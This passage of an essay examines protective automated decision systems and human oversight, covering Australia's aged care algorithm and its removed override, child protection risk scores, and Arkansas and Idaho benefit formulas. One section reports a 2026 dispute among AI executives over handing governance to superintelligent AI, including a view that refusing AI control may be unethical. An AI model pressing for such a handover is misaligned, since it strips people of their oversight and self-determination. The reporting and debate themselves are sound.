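The French writer Alexis de Tocqueville feared a milder outcome than Lewis did. His *What Sort of Despotism Democratic Nations Have to Fear* (1840) describes "an immense and tutelary power" that watches over people's lives and is "absolute, minute, regular, provident, and mild". He wrote that it would resemble a parent if it aimed to prepare people for adulthood. Liberty Fund's *Tocqueville warns how administrative despotism might come to a democracy like America* reprints a passage in which this power covers society with "small, complicated, minute, and uniform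 rules" without breaking people's wills.

Tocqueville's comparison with a parent suggests testing whether a system prepares people to do without it. Restrictions on a teenager end when she turns 18, but those on an adult whom the software has mistaken for a teenager have no set end date. It would be unfair to apply this test to home care, though, because a woman of 84 may never manage without help. A few hours of care a week may let her stay out of a nursing home, where she would have much less say over her day. Depending on an agency can leave someone freer than she would be without its help, provided that the agency can't cut her off at will.

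The philosopher Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) centres on what he calls domination, which means living under someone's power to interfere at will, whether or not they use it. Pettit considers a slave whose kind master never beats him or gives him a cruel order. He thinks the slave is unfree because everything he enjoys depends on his master's continuing goodwill, so he has to watch the master's mood and stay in favour. On a view that equates freedom with non-interference, the slave might seem to have plenty of it.

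Pettit proposes contestability as the remedy. Requiring individual consent to every decision would make it impossible to collect a tax or protect a child from a violent father. Under contestability, people must be able to challenge a decision on grounds that the authorities have to take seriously, they need a practical way to do so, and a forum must hear the challenge properly and be able to act on it. A state that meets these conditions can interfere with someone without dominating her. If an agency doesn't meet them, it dominates Mrs Novak even when it is kind and gives her exactly the hours she needs that year.

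Ira Glasser, who had led the New York Civil Liberties Union, made the same kind of case against American welfare agencies in *Doing Good: The Limits of Benevolence* (1978), which he wrote with David Rothman and two others. He argued that Americans had long used the Bill of Rights to restrain the police but had trusted social workers, schools and hospitals as friends of the people they served. So these people had few enforceable rights against institutions with great power over them. Glasser wanted to keep the services but let people accept help without giving up the protections they would have against a police officer.

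### What defenders of protection reply

Some philosophers reject Mill's starting point. In *Against Autonomy* (2013), Sarah Conly draws on psychological research showing that people often choose poor means to their own ends. A smoker may want a long life and still misjudge the risk or keep putting off quitting. Conly argues that the state may then coerce him, and that this can respect him more than leaving him to ruin plans he cares about. She would ban cigarettes, but she doesn't want the state to choose people's goals for them. For Conly, a measure must serve ends that people really have, it must work, its benefits must exceed its costs, and there must be no more efficient way to get the same result.

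Conly has a good answer to the claim that adults always know best, but her argument doesn't show that a protective system should escape checks, because each of her conditions depends on facts that somebody has to verify. She also writes mainly about general laws. Legislators can ban cigarettes without deciding whether a particular man smokes against his own wishes. But when a program labels one patient suicidal, the label may be false even if the policy is sound.

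The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defend a milder version in *Nudge* (2008). An employer might enrol new staff in a pension unless they opt out. More of them will save, and anyone who would rather have the money now can still take it. They argue that some option has to be the default, so the employer may as well choose the one that leaves most people better off. If opting out is easy, the right to do so serves partly as an appeal. As a further check, Thaler and Sunstein say a government should never nudge people in a way it would be unwilling to defend in public.

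OpenAI's treatment of accounts whose age is uncertain looks a little like a nudge, since an adult can leave the teenage version by proving her age. How mild it is depends on how hard it is to leave. One adult may not mind sending a selfie to an outside firm, while another may have no identity document and strongly object to giving anyone a scan of her face. Mill wrote of taxes on drink that "Every increase of cost is a prohibition" to people who cannot pay it, and the same applies to demands for personal data or paperwork. The option to leave also does nothing for people who never notice the default, and most defaults work because few people change them.

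A more practical objection to strong checks is that they take time and money that vulnerable people need. The US Supreme Court accepted a form of this objection in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge, whose disability benefits the government had stopped, argued that he should have had a full hearing first. The justices ruled that a hearing afterwards was enough, with back pay if he won. They warned that the cost of more procedure "may in the end come out of the pockets of the deserving". In dissent, Justice William Brennan pointed out that after the payments stopped, Eldridge's family had lost their home and furniture and had to sleep in one bed, hardships that back pay would come too late to prevent.

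Some invented figures illustrate the trade-off in home care. Suppose an appeal costs the agency $900 and an hour of care costs $60, so each appeal uses money that would buy 15 hours of care. If one appeal in three succeeds, the agency spends the equivalent of 45 hours to correct one decision. A person who wins four more hours a week receives 208 extra hours over the next year. If the budget is fixed, other people lose 253 hours of care, of which 208 go to someone with a better claim and 45 are used up by the appeals.

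That may be worthwhile, but only if the people who appeal have the better claims. They may instead be the ones with educated children who can write a strong letter, in which case appeals shift help away from people who don't complain. This is a serious problem for a system that relies on appeals alone, but much less of one for a check that reaches people who never complain, such as reassessing a random sample of cases.

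Delay matters more in child protection. A caseworker who finds a toddler alone with a loaded gun can't wait three weeks for a judge, and few defenders of procedure would ask her to. She can act at once, but she must justify her decision to a court within days. The New South Wales Board's power was different because the Board could use it without an emergency, and parents had to start any court case themselves.

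### Could good results replace the right to object?

Suppose a care program is better than the nurses it replaced and sets the right level of care in 97 per cent of cases. Among 40,000 applicants, 1,200 still have the wrong level, and the accuracy rate doesn't show which ones. Mrs Novak knows whether she can get into a bath, but if she has no way to report that, the agency loses information it could have used to improve that rate, and she has to live with an error she could have pointed out in a minute.

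Who certifies the results also matters. Driving is an easy case because nearly everyone agrees that crashes are bad, and police, hospitals and insurers all count them. Child protection is much harder because once officials have removed a child, nobody can observe what would have happened at home. If she comes to no harm in foster care, the removal looks like a success whether or not her home was dangerous. A researcher would have to compare similar children who were and were not removed, and would still have to choose how to weigh a prevented injury against a childhood away from her parents.

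An agency that chooses how to measure its success and reports its own results is judging itself, as the New South Wales Board did with complaints about Kinchela. It could ask the people it serves whether they are satisfied, but a small child can't answer, and a woman who depends on the agency for help bathing may not want to criticize it. It could hire an outside auditor with full access to its records, which would give its claim of good results some credibility, but that audit would itself be a check on the system.

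Abiri argues that even a "perfectly benevolent AI" could face a crisis of legitimacy, meaning that the public might not accept its authority as rightful. As evidence, he cites social media platforms, which made it far easier to speak and organise, yet people still asked why a handful of firms should set the rules. His remedy is fairly modest. He would accept public principles, short letters giving reasons for important decisions, and a reliable second look, without an explanation of every calculation.

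His argument is limited because it concerns what people believe. People can accept a harmful system because it is well advertised, or reject a good one because of a rumour. Pettit's test is harder to pass through public relations because it depends on whether Mrs Novak can actually get her case reopened. On both arguments, accuracy cannot give anyone the authority to decide.

### The 2026 dispute over handing decisions to AI

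In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies publicly disagreed about a much larger version of this question: whether people should hand decisions to superintelligent AI (systems far more capable than any human).

The dispute intensified on 25 November, when the news site Axios published Madison Mills's report *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (2026). Mills wrote that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, believe humanity will hand authority to AI systems, and in many cases should. On this view, once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to give it control becomes irrational or even unethical. Supporters compare handing over control to giving up driving once self-driving cars are safer. Mills relied on unnamed people familiar with the company's internal discussions,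 and on an old company slide, made public in a lawsuit, that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

She also collected public remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February he said of life-and-death decisions that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In a 2024 essay he suggested a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans", perhaps based on human values. But he also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions.

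Rival executives had been speaking against the idea without naming Anthropic. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," wrote Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." His colleague Dean Ball had given a lecture at Harvard in October about a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will take over running society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people share this view because they think the takeover is "inevitable", not because they think it is good. Ball notes in *The Silent Consensus* (2026), a published version of the lecture, that the views are his own.

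*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), an essay against rule by a benevolent AI, gives some support to Ball's description. An employee of a large AI company told Teslo that such rule was not his "preferred outcome" but was still much better than his greatest fear, that everyone might die. Teslo's impression was that many people in San Francisco think this way, but she had been there for only three weeks, so it is anecdotal.

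Amodei responded in a post on the day of the Axios report, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) covers the post, in which he said that neither efficiency nor security was worth the loss of "legitimacy or self-determination". He accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), he compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, in which a faster decision would not justify giving up self-government. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) points out that he did not address his previous remarks on the topic, although Castro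 reports that he cited essays and interviews in which he had called for democratic oversight.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the Axios framing was unfair to Amodei and found Amodei's reply consistent with his other public statements. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, also complains that most AI companies reject a handover without having a better plan. He knows of only one alternative that isn't at least as bad as a handover, which is not building superintelligent AI.

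The executives are closer on the main principle than their quarrel suggests. Altman called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea" at a conference that month. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei also called handing governance to AI a "terrible idea". Amodei distinguishes governing from completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, and has "mixed" views about letting AI complete such tasks alone.

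That distinction is hard to apply to protective systems. Working out Mrs Novak's care level is a task, with a form to fill in and a number to calculate, but it is also her government's decision about what she will receive. Officials could automate all of it, for good reasons and with good average results, without anyone voting to let a machine govern her.

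## Human override: who can change the output before it takes effect

With an override, Mrs Novak's assessor could have entered a higher level on the afternoon of the visit, and nobody would have needed to appeal. How useful an override is depends on what the assessor has to do to use it and whether her judgement is better than the program's.

### From advice to no override

Agencies differ widely in how much power they give staff to change an output. When the output is advice, the assessor sees "level 3" and enters whatever level she thinks is right. When it is a default, level 3 takes effect unless she changes it, and she normally has to write down why. A more cautious agency lets her change it only if a supervisor agrees. Some agencies allow no override, so she can correct a wrong answer on the form but must accept the level the corrected form produces.

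An agency that allows any override can truthfully say that a human has the final word, but small differences in the effort required affect whether assessors use it. An assessor with three more visits that day might enter level 5 if the form asked for her own opinion, yet leave a default of level 3 alone because changing it means twenty minutes of typing. If she needs a supervisor's agreement, she has to persuade someone who has never met Mrs Novak and may be watching the budget. But a supervisor can also stop an assessor from giving extra hours to the clients she likes.

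An assessor who can no longer override the program's output may change her answers to get the result she thinks is right. She might record that a client can't dress alone when the client can, but takes half an hour. The client gets the hours of care, but the agency's records now overstate the client's frailty. Anyone who later uses those records to adjust the program will build in the exaggeration.

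### How Australia's tool sets a level

Since 1 November 2025, Australia has not allowed anyone to override the ongoing level of home care that its software sets for an older person. The program, Support at Home, has eight such levels, which were worth about $11,000 to $78,000 a year when it began.

The assessor records the older person's answers, in person or by telephone, in the Integrated Assessment Tool, a digital form that includes 11 clinical questionnaires for use as needed. An algorithm with three layers sets the level, according to emails and briefing papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom-of-information law. The layers cover what the person can do, how well they already get help with what they can't do, and "compounding factors" that make their case more complex than similar cases. An assessment delegate, an official with the legal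 power to decide, then approves the level.

The Aged Care Rules, which have legal force, set out the layers for abilities and existing help but not the regression equations for the compounding factors. Part of the algorithm therefore seems to consist of weights derived statistically from past assessments, although the ANAO, the national audit office, calls the algorithm rules-based. A separate algorithm assigns each person a priority category, which affects how long they wait for the money.

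The department's main argument for a strict algorithm is fairness. It wants people with similar needs to get the same funding, and an override would let a woman in Perth get more help than a woman in Hobart with the same needs because her assessor was more generous. Sam Rae, the aged care minister, made a similar case in a March 2026 interview reported by HelloCare (2026), an aged care news site. He said that a qualified person still spends "many hours" gathering the information, and that the automated part only applies rules that must apply equally to everyone.

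The argument has force because assessors do disagree, but an algorithm can treat people alike and still give all of them too little. Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* points out that each of the 11 questionnaires has its own error rate and that the errors compound when the tool combines them. Some errors presumably also cancel out. The article's more serious complaint is that nobody has studied how well the results predict the services people later need.

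### How assessors lost the override

The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that a Senate inquiry heard the decision to remove the override dated from the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, delivered in May 2024. Assessors seem not to have known. One delegate, quoted by HelloCare in February 2026, recalled being told in training in May 2025 that "we would have the option". If both accounts are right, trainers were still promising an override a year after the government had decided against it. Rae has attributed the idea that an override was removed to a "misunderstanding".

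The released emails show officials working on the wording in October 2025, weeks before the launch. On 14 October the head of the assessment branch circulated points on the override, noting that delegates must set levels by the "criteria, methods or procedures prescribed by the rules". Five days later an official commented on a list of example scenarios and thought that some draft instructions "still run into the authority issue", presumably meaning whether delegates had any legal power to depart from the algorithm. The department blacked out most of that exchange, citing exemptions for internal deliberation and legal advice. It told assessors that the change rested on "clear legal guidance", but outsiders can't check what the guidance was.

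The department planned to announce the new manual on 31 October, the day before the launch. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks ‘AI’ v ‘algorithm’ rather than answer the question* reports that providers and assessors heard about the change only a few days before it took effect.

The override button stayed in the software. Assessors could still use it to recommend residential care or a short-term service, such as end-of-life care, but not to move someone from level 3 to level 4. If they pressed it anyway, the software would prompt them for a reason. The department said it would monitor the button's use and raise any misuse with the assessor's employer, a contractor. It promised to take a "supportive and educational approach" at first. It made no exception for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people, and suggested that assessors use culturally appropriate questionnaires instead.

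Senator Scarr (2026), in *Senate Speech*, disputed the department's reading of the law. He objected that section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules, on which the department relied, does not mention overrides. He sat on the committee that had examined the Rules, and said nobody had suggested there that guidelines would prevent overrides. The omission may not help assessors, because if the Act requires a delegate to follow the criteria in the Rules, and the Rules provide no exception, she probably has no power to make one. The Commonwealth Ombudsman later agreed that the law gave assessors no such power.

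The Commonwealth Ombudsman had warned agencies about this kind of problem only weeks before the launch in *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025), which used one man's complaint to explain why agencies need to be willing to check automated decisions.

### What the trials tested

Critics often say that the government never trialled the algorithm. Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that this emerged at Senate estimates, where senators question officials about spending. The department replies that it ran 22,000 live trials. Both claims have some merit because they are about different things.

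In April 2023 the department began a three-month pilot to collect data for building a classification system. Assessors completed 22,002 assessments with the new form. The consulting firm Taylor Fry then reviewed the data, but not the model that the department was building from it. Some questionnaires were hardly used. Fewer than 3 per cent of participants completed the depression scale, for example, probably because few met the criteria for it. Assessors very rarely used the memory and thinking tests, including one designed for Indigenous people, until the department reminded them halfway through the pilot.

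Taylor Fry assumed that the system would at first run alongside human funding decisions, and called it "prudent" to run such systems for a time with no direct effect on funding. The firm wrote that the question of whether the system would work well enough to remove the human decision-maker was "out of scope". So we can learn a good deal about the form from the 22,000 assessments, but we cannot use them to justify removing the override.

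The department also used more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 to adjust the algorithm, but this did not test the final version on new cases. HelloCare reported in June 2026 that the department's secretary had confirmed nobody trialled the final version before the launch. The Nightly's *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies* adds that no outside expert had audited the actual results. Senator David Pocock described the missing test, in which clinicians would independently assess a set of older people to see whether the algorithm awards enough support to keep them safe at home.

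### What the review figures can show

An older person who disagrees with her level has 28 days from receiving the decision to ask the department in writing to reconsider it. According to Liao, the department received 989 such requests between November 2025 and early June 2026, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25 under the old system.

The algorithm may not explain all of the increase. Support at Home was a new program, and newspapers and senators were telling people that its decisions might be wrong. Some requests probably came from disagreements that an assessor would once have settled during the visit.

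The department had finalised 606 of the requests by early June:

| Outcome | Requests | Share of the 606 |
|---|---|---|
| Original decision affirmed | 92 | 15% |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 | 22% |
| Request withdrawn | 215 | 35% |
| No legal standing | 102 | 17% |
| Not accounted for | 65 | 11% |

Reviewers therefore changed 132 of the 224 decisions they considered on the merits, or 59 per cent. Including the 65 unexplained requests, the share could be anywhere from 46 per cent, if reviewers affirmed the decision in all of them, to 68 per cent, if they changed it in all of them. The 215 withdrawals are also hard to interpret, because some people may have given up and others may have got what they wanted in another way.

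Reviewed cases should contain far more errors than average, because people who ask for a review usually have some reason to think that their level is too low. The 59 per cent figure therefore doesn't measure the algorithm's overall error rate. In 2024–25, under the old system, people requested fewer than one review for every thousand assessments.

The 59 per cent figure may also leave out errors that an override would correct. If the Rules bind reviewers too, as the 28-day rule bound Mrs Novak's, reviewers can't correct a formula that undervalues dementia. Some of the 92 affirmed decisions may therefore have applied a bad formula correctly, and some of the 132 changes may have corrected mistakes by assessors. The delegate who complained about the missing override also said that some assessors enter clinically inaccurate information and that this affects the outcome.

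Ageing Australia, an industry body critical of the government, says it has more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. These examples can show what kinds of mistakes occur, but not how often.

SBS News reported the case of John Wilson, who was almost 92 when he faced a ten-month wait for his funding. His daughter wrote to the minister that this was "quite possibly a lifetime in my father's case". Her parents spent $2,000 from their part-pension on a ramp and a rented fall monitor. He died in late April 2026, and the funding came through three weeks later. An assessor who could change his priority category might have moved him up the queue. But with a fixed budget, somebody else would have waited longer, and the case doesn't show whether that person's need was greater than his.

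### The Senate, the Ombudsman and the route planned for 2027

In early June 2026 the government promised urgent priority to people with motor neurone disease, a fatal illness that can take away the ability to walk, speak and swallow within months. The tool had repeatedly failed to account for how quickly some of them were getting worse. Rae said he was "not satisfied" with the part of the tool that sets priorities and asked the department for findings within three months. The new rule will help only people with that diagnosis, so someone who declines just as fast from a different disease still depends on somebody noticing and changing the Rules again.

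On 2 July the Senate passed a bill to restore the override, sponsored jointly by the Greens, the Coalition and Pocock (The Greens, *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate*, 2026). The bill would let a qualified assessor replace the algorithm's result, require decision notices to explain how the tool was used, and entitle anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 to a reassessment if they thought the result was wrong.

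According to Aged Care Insite, assessors could use the new power when the tool had underestimated someone's needs or priority. A power to correct only underestimates would protect the people most at risk of harm, but its corrections would only increase spending. If assessors in Mrs Novak's invented system gave one in ten of the 40,000 applicants two extra hours a week at $60 an hour, the bill would rise by about $25 million a year. Parliament would have to find that money or let other people wait longer. Still, if the extra hours only correct mistakes, the old budget looked sufficient partly because the algorithm was undercounting need.

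The bill has little chance of becoming law, because the governing Labor Party voted against it and can block it in the House of Representatives. On the day it passed the Senate, Rae conceded that the government would allow decisions to be reviewed in extenuating circumstances. Brown, in *Labor backs down on irreversible age care algorithm*, reported this as letting humans overrule the tool. Liao describes a narrower escalation pathway for complex cases, in which assessors can change the system's inputs but the algorithm still determines the funding. Craig Gear of the Older Persons Advocacy Network, which had welcomed the concession, said details such as how to appeal still needed clarification.

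The Senate went further in August and voted for a motion that The Greens' *Labor humiliation* describes as a vote to scrap automated aged care assessments. Such a motion expresses the Senate's opinion but doesn't change the law, and the tool stayed in use.

The Ombudsman opened an investigation in April and published the results on 26 October. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. Public information did not adequately explain how answers led to results, and the department had not complied with two recommendations from the royal commission into Robodebt, an earlier automated welfare scheme. The Ombudsman said the tool would be a "technological black box" unless the department became more open about it.

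A year earlier, in one of the released emails, an official had written that the algorithm "is not a black box model" and that independent experts could examine it. The two statements are compatible because only the department could read its equations. On 6 October 2026, shortly before the Ombudsman's report, the department published information about the classification algorithm. The Ombudsman welcomed this but wasn't sure that outside experts could use it to reproduce a result.

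In reply, the department cited its 22,000 trials and 200,000 later assessments. The Ombudsman answered that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. The report makes a strong case that the department ran the system badly, but the Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong.

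The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department only "noted" this recommendation and pointed to its narrower process for complex cases. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027. It has commissioned an independent review of how the tool sets levels and priorities, and plans to publish the report in the first half of 2027.

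In an interim report in November, an Australian Senate committee called for an immediate change in the law to let assessors override the aged care algorithm, according to Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026).

A route for exceptional circumstances is much weaker than an override. Someone has to decide that a case is exceptional before anyone reconsiders the level, and an ordinary mistake may not qualify. If the formula places thousands of people with early dementia one level too low, the error is too common for any of their cases to be exceptional.

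### Do staff correct a score or follow it?

The Australian argument depends on the assumption that an assessor who could override the tool would improve on its results. Little direct evidence exists for home care, but researchers have studied the same question in child protection, where American officials have used risk scores for a decade.

In Allegheny County, a call screener takes a report that a child may be at risk and decides whether to send an investigator. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool searches the county's records about the family and produces a score from 1 to 20. The score is advisory for most calls, but the highest scores trigger an investigation unless a supervisor agrees to drop it. The tool is not used to decide whether to remove a child from home, although an investigation can lead to that.

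For a time after the tool's launch in 2016, a software fault miscalculated some of the inputs, so screeners saw scores that were too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, 2020) compared the correct scores with what the screeners did, to see whether they noticed the bad ones. The tool had changed the screeners' behaviour, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when departing from it required a supervisor's approval.

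They could do this because they had other information. A screener had heard the caller describe the child and could look at the family's history, so a low score beside an alarming report might make her suspicious. An Australian assessor who has watched someone try to stand up is in a similar position. However, the researchers counted a displayed score as wrong only if it differed from the score the tool should have produced. Their study shows that screeners resisted miscalculated scores, but not whether they would notice a fault in the model itself.

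In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton, Anna Kawakami and colleagues compared four years of decisions by a county's child welfare screeners with what would have happened if the county had followed its algorithm alone. With the algorithm alone, the investigation rate would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. The screeners' decisions reduced the gap to 9 points. In interviews, the screeners said they considered the whole situation and adjusted for the algorithm's mistakes.

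The county never let the algorithm decide alone, so the 20-point gap is hypothetical. A smaller gap also doesn't prove the decisions were better, because the screeners might have narrowed it by leaving some Black children in danger. The researchers' results on accuracy were more mixed than those on race.

Both studies describe an older version of the tool. The county has revised its model since the launch and still uses it.

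Neither study shows whether children are safer when staff see a score at all. *Better Together?* (2025), by Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills, tested this in a field experiment at an American child protection agency. The experiment randomized whether the workers discussing a report could see an algorithm's risk score. When they could, fewer of the children were later injured, and racial disparities narrowed.

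Grimon and Mills found that the workers became better at choosing which children to investigate whatever the score was, not that they followed the score and investigated the riskiest families. Notes from the workers' discussions suggest that the score may have freed them to concentrate on other details of the allegation. If so, the agency would have lost much of the benefit by making the score binding or by refusing to use an algorithm at all. The experiment took place at a single agency, though, and other agencies may have less experienced staff or less time to discuss each report.

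Elsewhere, discretion has made decisions less equal. Kentucky judges had to consider a risk score when they set bail, and the default for defendants at low or moderate risk was release without money bail. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Alex Albright found that judges were more likely to override that default for Black defendants at moderate risk than for similar white defendants. Allegheny's screeners used the same kind of power to narrow a racial gap. An override lets the knowledge and prejudices of the person using it affect the decision.

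Home care differs from both settings, so it is risky to assume that Australian assessors would do as well as the American workers. A screener in Allegheny decides without meeting the family, while an Australian assessor may spend hours with an older woman and then have to disappoint her. The assessor therefore has better information but also a stronger reason to be generous. Errors are harder to detect in home care too, because injuries appear in hospital records but nobody routinely records that a woman has stopped washing.

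### Green's case against relying on oversight

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by the legal and policy scholar Ben Green, compares 41 policies that call for some form of human oversight with research on how people use algorithms. Green argues that governments rely far too much on human overseers, because most people cannot do what these policies ask. They defer to the algorithm when it is wrong or override it when it is right, and neither training nor explanations reliably help.

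He thinks that ineffective oversight can be worse than none. A legislator who would never let a dubious algorithm decide on its own may accept it once someone promises that a human will check each result. When a decision goes wrong, the agency and the software firm can blame the official who gave the final approval, even though she may have had two minutes to review it and no way of seeing how the program worked.

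Removing the override doesn't solve this problem, because people can then blame the machine instead. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* uses the term "agency laundering" for attributing a hard decision to an algorithm so that nobody seems to have made it. An Australian assessor can tell an angry family that the computer set the level, and the minister can say, as Rae did, that "An algorithm is just a process." But people in government chose the formula and the budget, and decided that assessors could not change the result.

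Green would move the main check from the individual official to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision and produce evidence that any planned human oversight works in practice. The agency could go ahead only after the public and its representatives had reviewed and approved its case.

Green's evidence is a good reason to distrust an override that exists only on paper, but it doesn't prove that every override fails. He wrote before the results of the Grimon and Mills experiment were available, and the screeners in Allegheny did catch some errors. A weakness of his own proposal is that an agency can commission a flattering study and a government with a majority can approve its own plans. Labor had the votes in the House to block the override bill, so it could probably have won approval for the tool there too.

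Even so, under Green's process the Australian department would have needed evidence, before November 2025, that the algorithm worked without a human able to change its result. Taylor Fry had expressly not examined this. The department would also have had to consult the public, but officials admitted to the Senate that they had not consulted providers or advocates before removing the override.

The independent review due in 2027 could still collect some of that evidence. The government could pick some assessors at random and let them override the tool for six months. Clinicians could then visit a sample of the older people assessed and judge whether each had enough help, without knowing which levels came from an override. This would cost little compared with the Support at Home budget, and the results would show whether the assessors were correcting the tool's mistakes or only being generous.

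## Notice and reasons: what a person must know to object

When nobody inside the agency corrects a wrong result, the person affected has to object, and to do that she first has to know that there was a decision. Mrs Novak learned this from her letter, but parents with a high risk score may see only an investigator at the door. Mrs Novak also has to know that software set her level. Otherwise she might blame the assessor and ask for a different one, who would enter the same facts into the same program.

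She also needs to see her recorded answers, which include the mistake about the bath, and the rule that did not count her falls. Finally, she needs to know which kind of challenge can correct each fault, because a reviewer who can correct an answer may have no power to change the rule.

American lawyers have challenged benefit algorithms mainly on three grounds, according to DREDF's *How automated benefits determinations violate disabled people's constitutional due process rights* (2021). They have argued that an agency cut benefits without adequate notice or clear standards, or that it adopted the algorithm without the public consultation the law requires for a new rule. They have also argued that the cuts were so deep that disabled people risked ending up in institutions, which can violate the Americans with Disabilities Act.

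### Arkansas: a mistake that no letter would have shown

For about 17 years, nurses in Arkansas used their own judgement to set weekly hours of home care for disabled people on Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes. They commonly allowed up to 56 hours. In January 2016 the state replaced the nurses' judgement with an algorithm that sorted people into tiers, each with a fixed number of hours, according to a case summary by Midpage (2017).

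Seven people sued in a state court. Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* records that they alleged an average cut of 43 per cent in their hours of help. That would reduce eight hours a day to about four and a half. Some of those affected went without food or stayed in soiled clothes.

The state had reasons for the change. The Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information* explains that federal officials had approved its new home-care program on the understanding that it would use an objective tool. The Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* points out that states also needed a way to share out scarce help.

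Federal judge D. Price Marshall ruled in 2016 that the department had not given adequate notice of the new way of setting hours. The ruling protected more than 7,000 people, according to *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016), an account by the plaintiffs' lawyers at Legal Aid of Arkansas. Medicaid rules require ten days' warning of a cut and bar the state from making it while a timely appeal is pending, according to the complaint in *Elder v. Gillespie* (2021), a later case in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas. Someone who doesn't understand the notice may miss the appeal deadline and lose hours of care at once.

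Even an excellent letter would not have revealed the worst mistake. During the litigation, lawyers discovered that the firm that installed the algorithm had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, which lowered the hours of hundreds of people, according to The Markup (2020). A woman with cerebral palsy could have read a full list of her answers and found every one correct, because the error was in how the system turned her answers into a tier. To find it, she would have needed the written rule, the calculation in her case and someone able to compare them.

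The state case depended on a simpler point, that the department's public notice of its new rules had apparently not mentioned the algorithm. In November 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting the seven, and ruled that they did not have to go through the department's appeals first. In May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen barred the department from using the algorithm until it had properly adopted a rule. A week later he again ordered it to stop, and to explain why he should not hold it in contempt, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge* (2018).

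Pi and colleagues advise people who contest AI systems to frame their complaint around procedural rights instead of a technical dispute. That worked in Arkansas, where the judges did not have to decide how well the algorithm measured anyone's needs. However, an agency can correct the procedure and keep using the tool.

The nurses did not get their old role back either. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool* reports that a federal Medicaid official told the state it could not use "nurse discretion to allocate attendant care hours". When Arkansas later changed systems, three people who had received 30 to 33 hours a week lost some or all of their care. *Huge win for Medicaid recipients in the federal 8th Circuit* (2022), from their lawyers at Legal Aid of Arkansas, describes a victory in the federal appeals court. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, another account from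 the plaintiffs' side, reports that the state then settled for almost $500,000 and agreed to give people better notice of the reasons for any cut.

### Idaho: what the formula rested on

Idaho's program for adults with developmental disabilities gave each person a yearly budget. Software calculated it by starting from a fixed sum and adjusting it for each answer on a form. For one woman, it started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, giving a subtotal of $30,167.94 before adjustments for her other needs.

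In July 2011 the state changed the formula, and many budgets fell. The notices gave the new amount without explaining why it was lower, according to Midpage's (2015) summary of K.W. v. Armstrong. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Richard Eppink, has said the state at first refused to disclose the formula because it was a trade secret. An early court order restored budgets to their previous level while the case continued.

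Once the lawyers had the formula and the records behind it, they could challenge more than the letters. According to the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016), the state began building the formula with 3,512 records and discarded about 1,300 as plainly wrong. Others had Medicaid numbers that matched nobody, or impossible figures, such as a budget of $24 million for one person. The final formula was based on only 733 records, about one in five.

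The state argued that 733 records were enough for sound statistics, which might have been true if the lost records had been a random selection. But one region had far too few records in the sample because it had changed how it kept its data, so the formula may have fitted people there badly. The state also showed that the average person spent less than the budget allowed. Judge B. Lynn Winmill replied that an average is weak evidence about the people at the bottom. The state's own staff estimated that the formula gave too little to between 10 and 15 per cent of participants, or roughly 360 to 540 of about 3,600 people, but nobody had checked the real number.

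Winmill ruled that such an unreliable formula deprived people of their benefits arbitrarily, which violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. He ordered the state to plan improvements and regular testing. He also rejected the state's third attempt at a notice. The draft had a box for the assessor to tick if she had "observed or verified" a change. If she ticked it because somebody had told her that a man could now dress himself, he would not learn who had said so or why she believed it, so he could not answer the claim.

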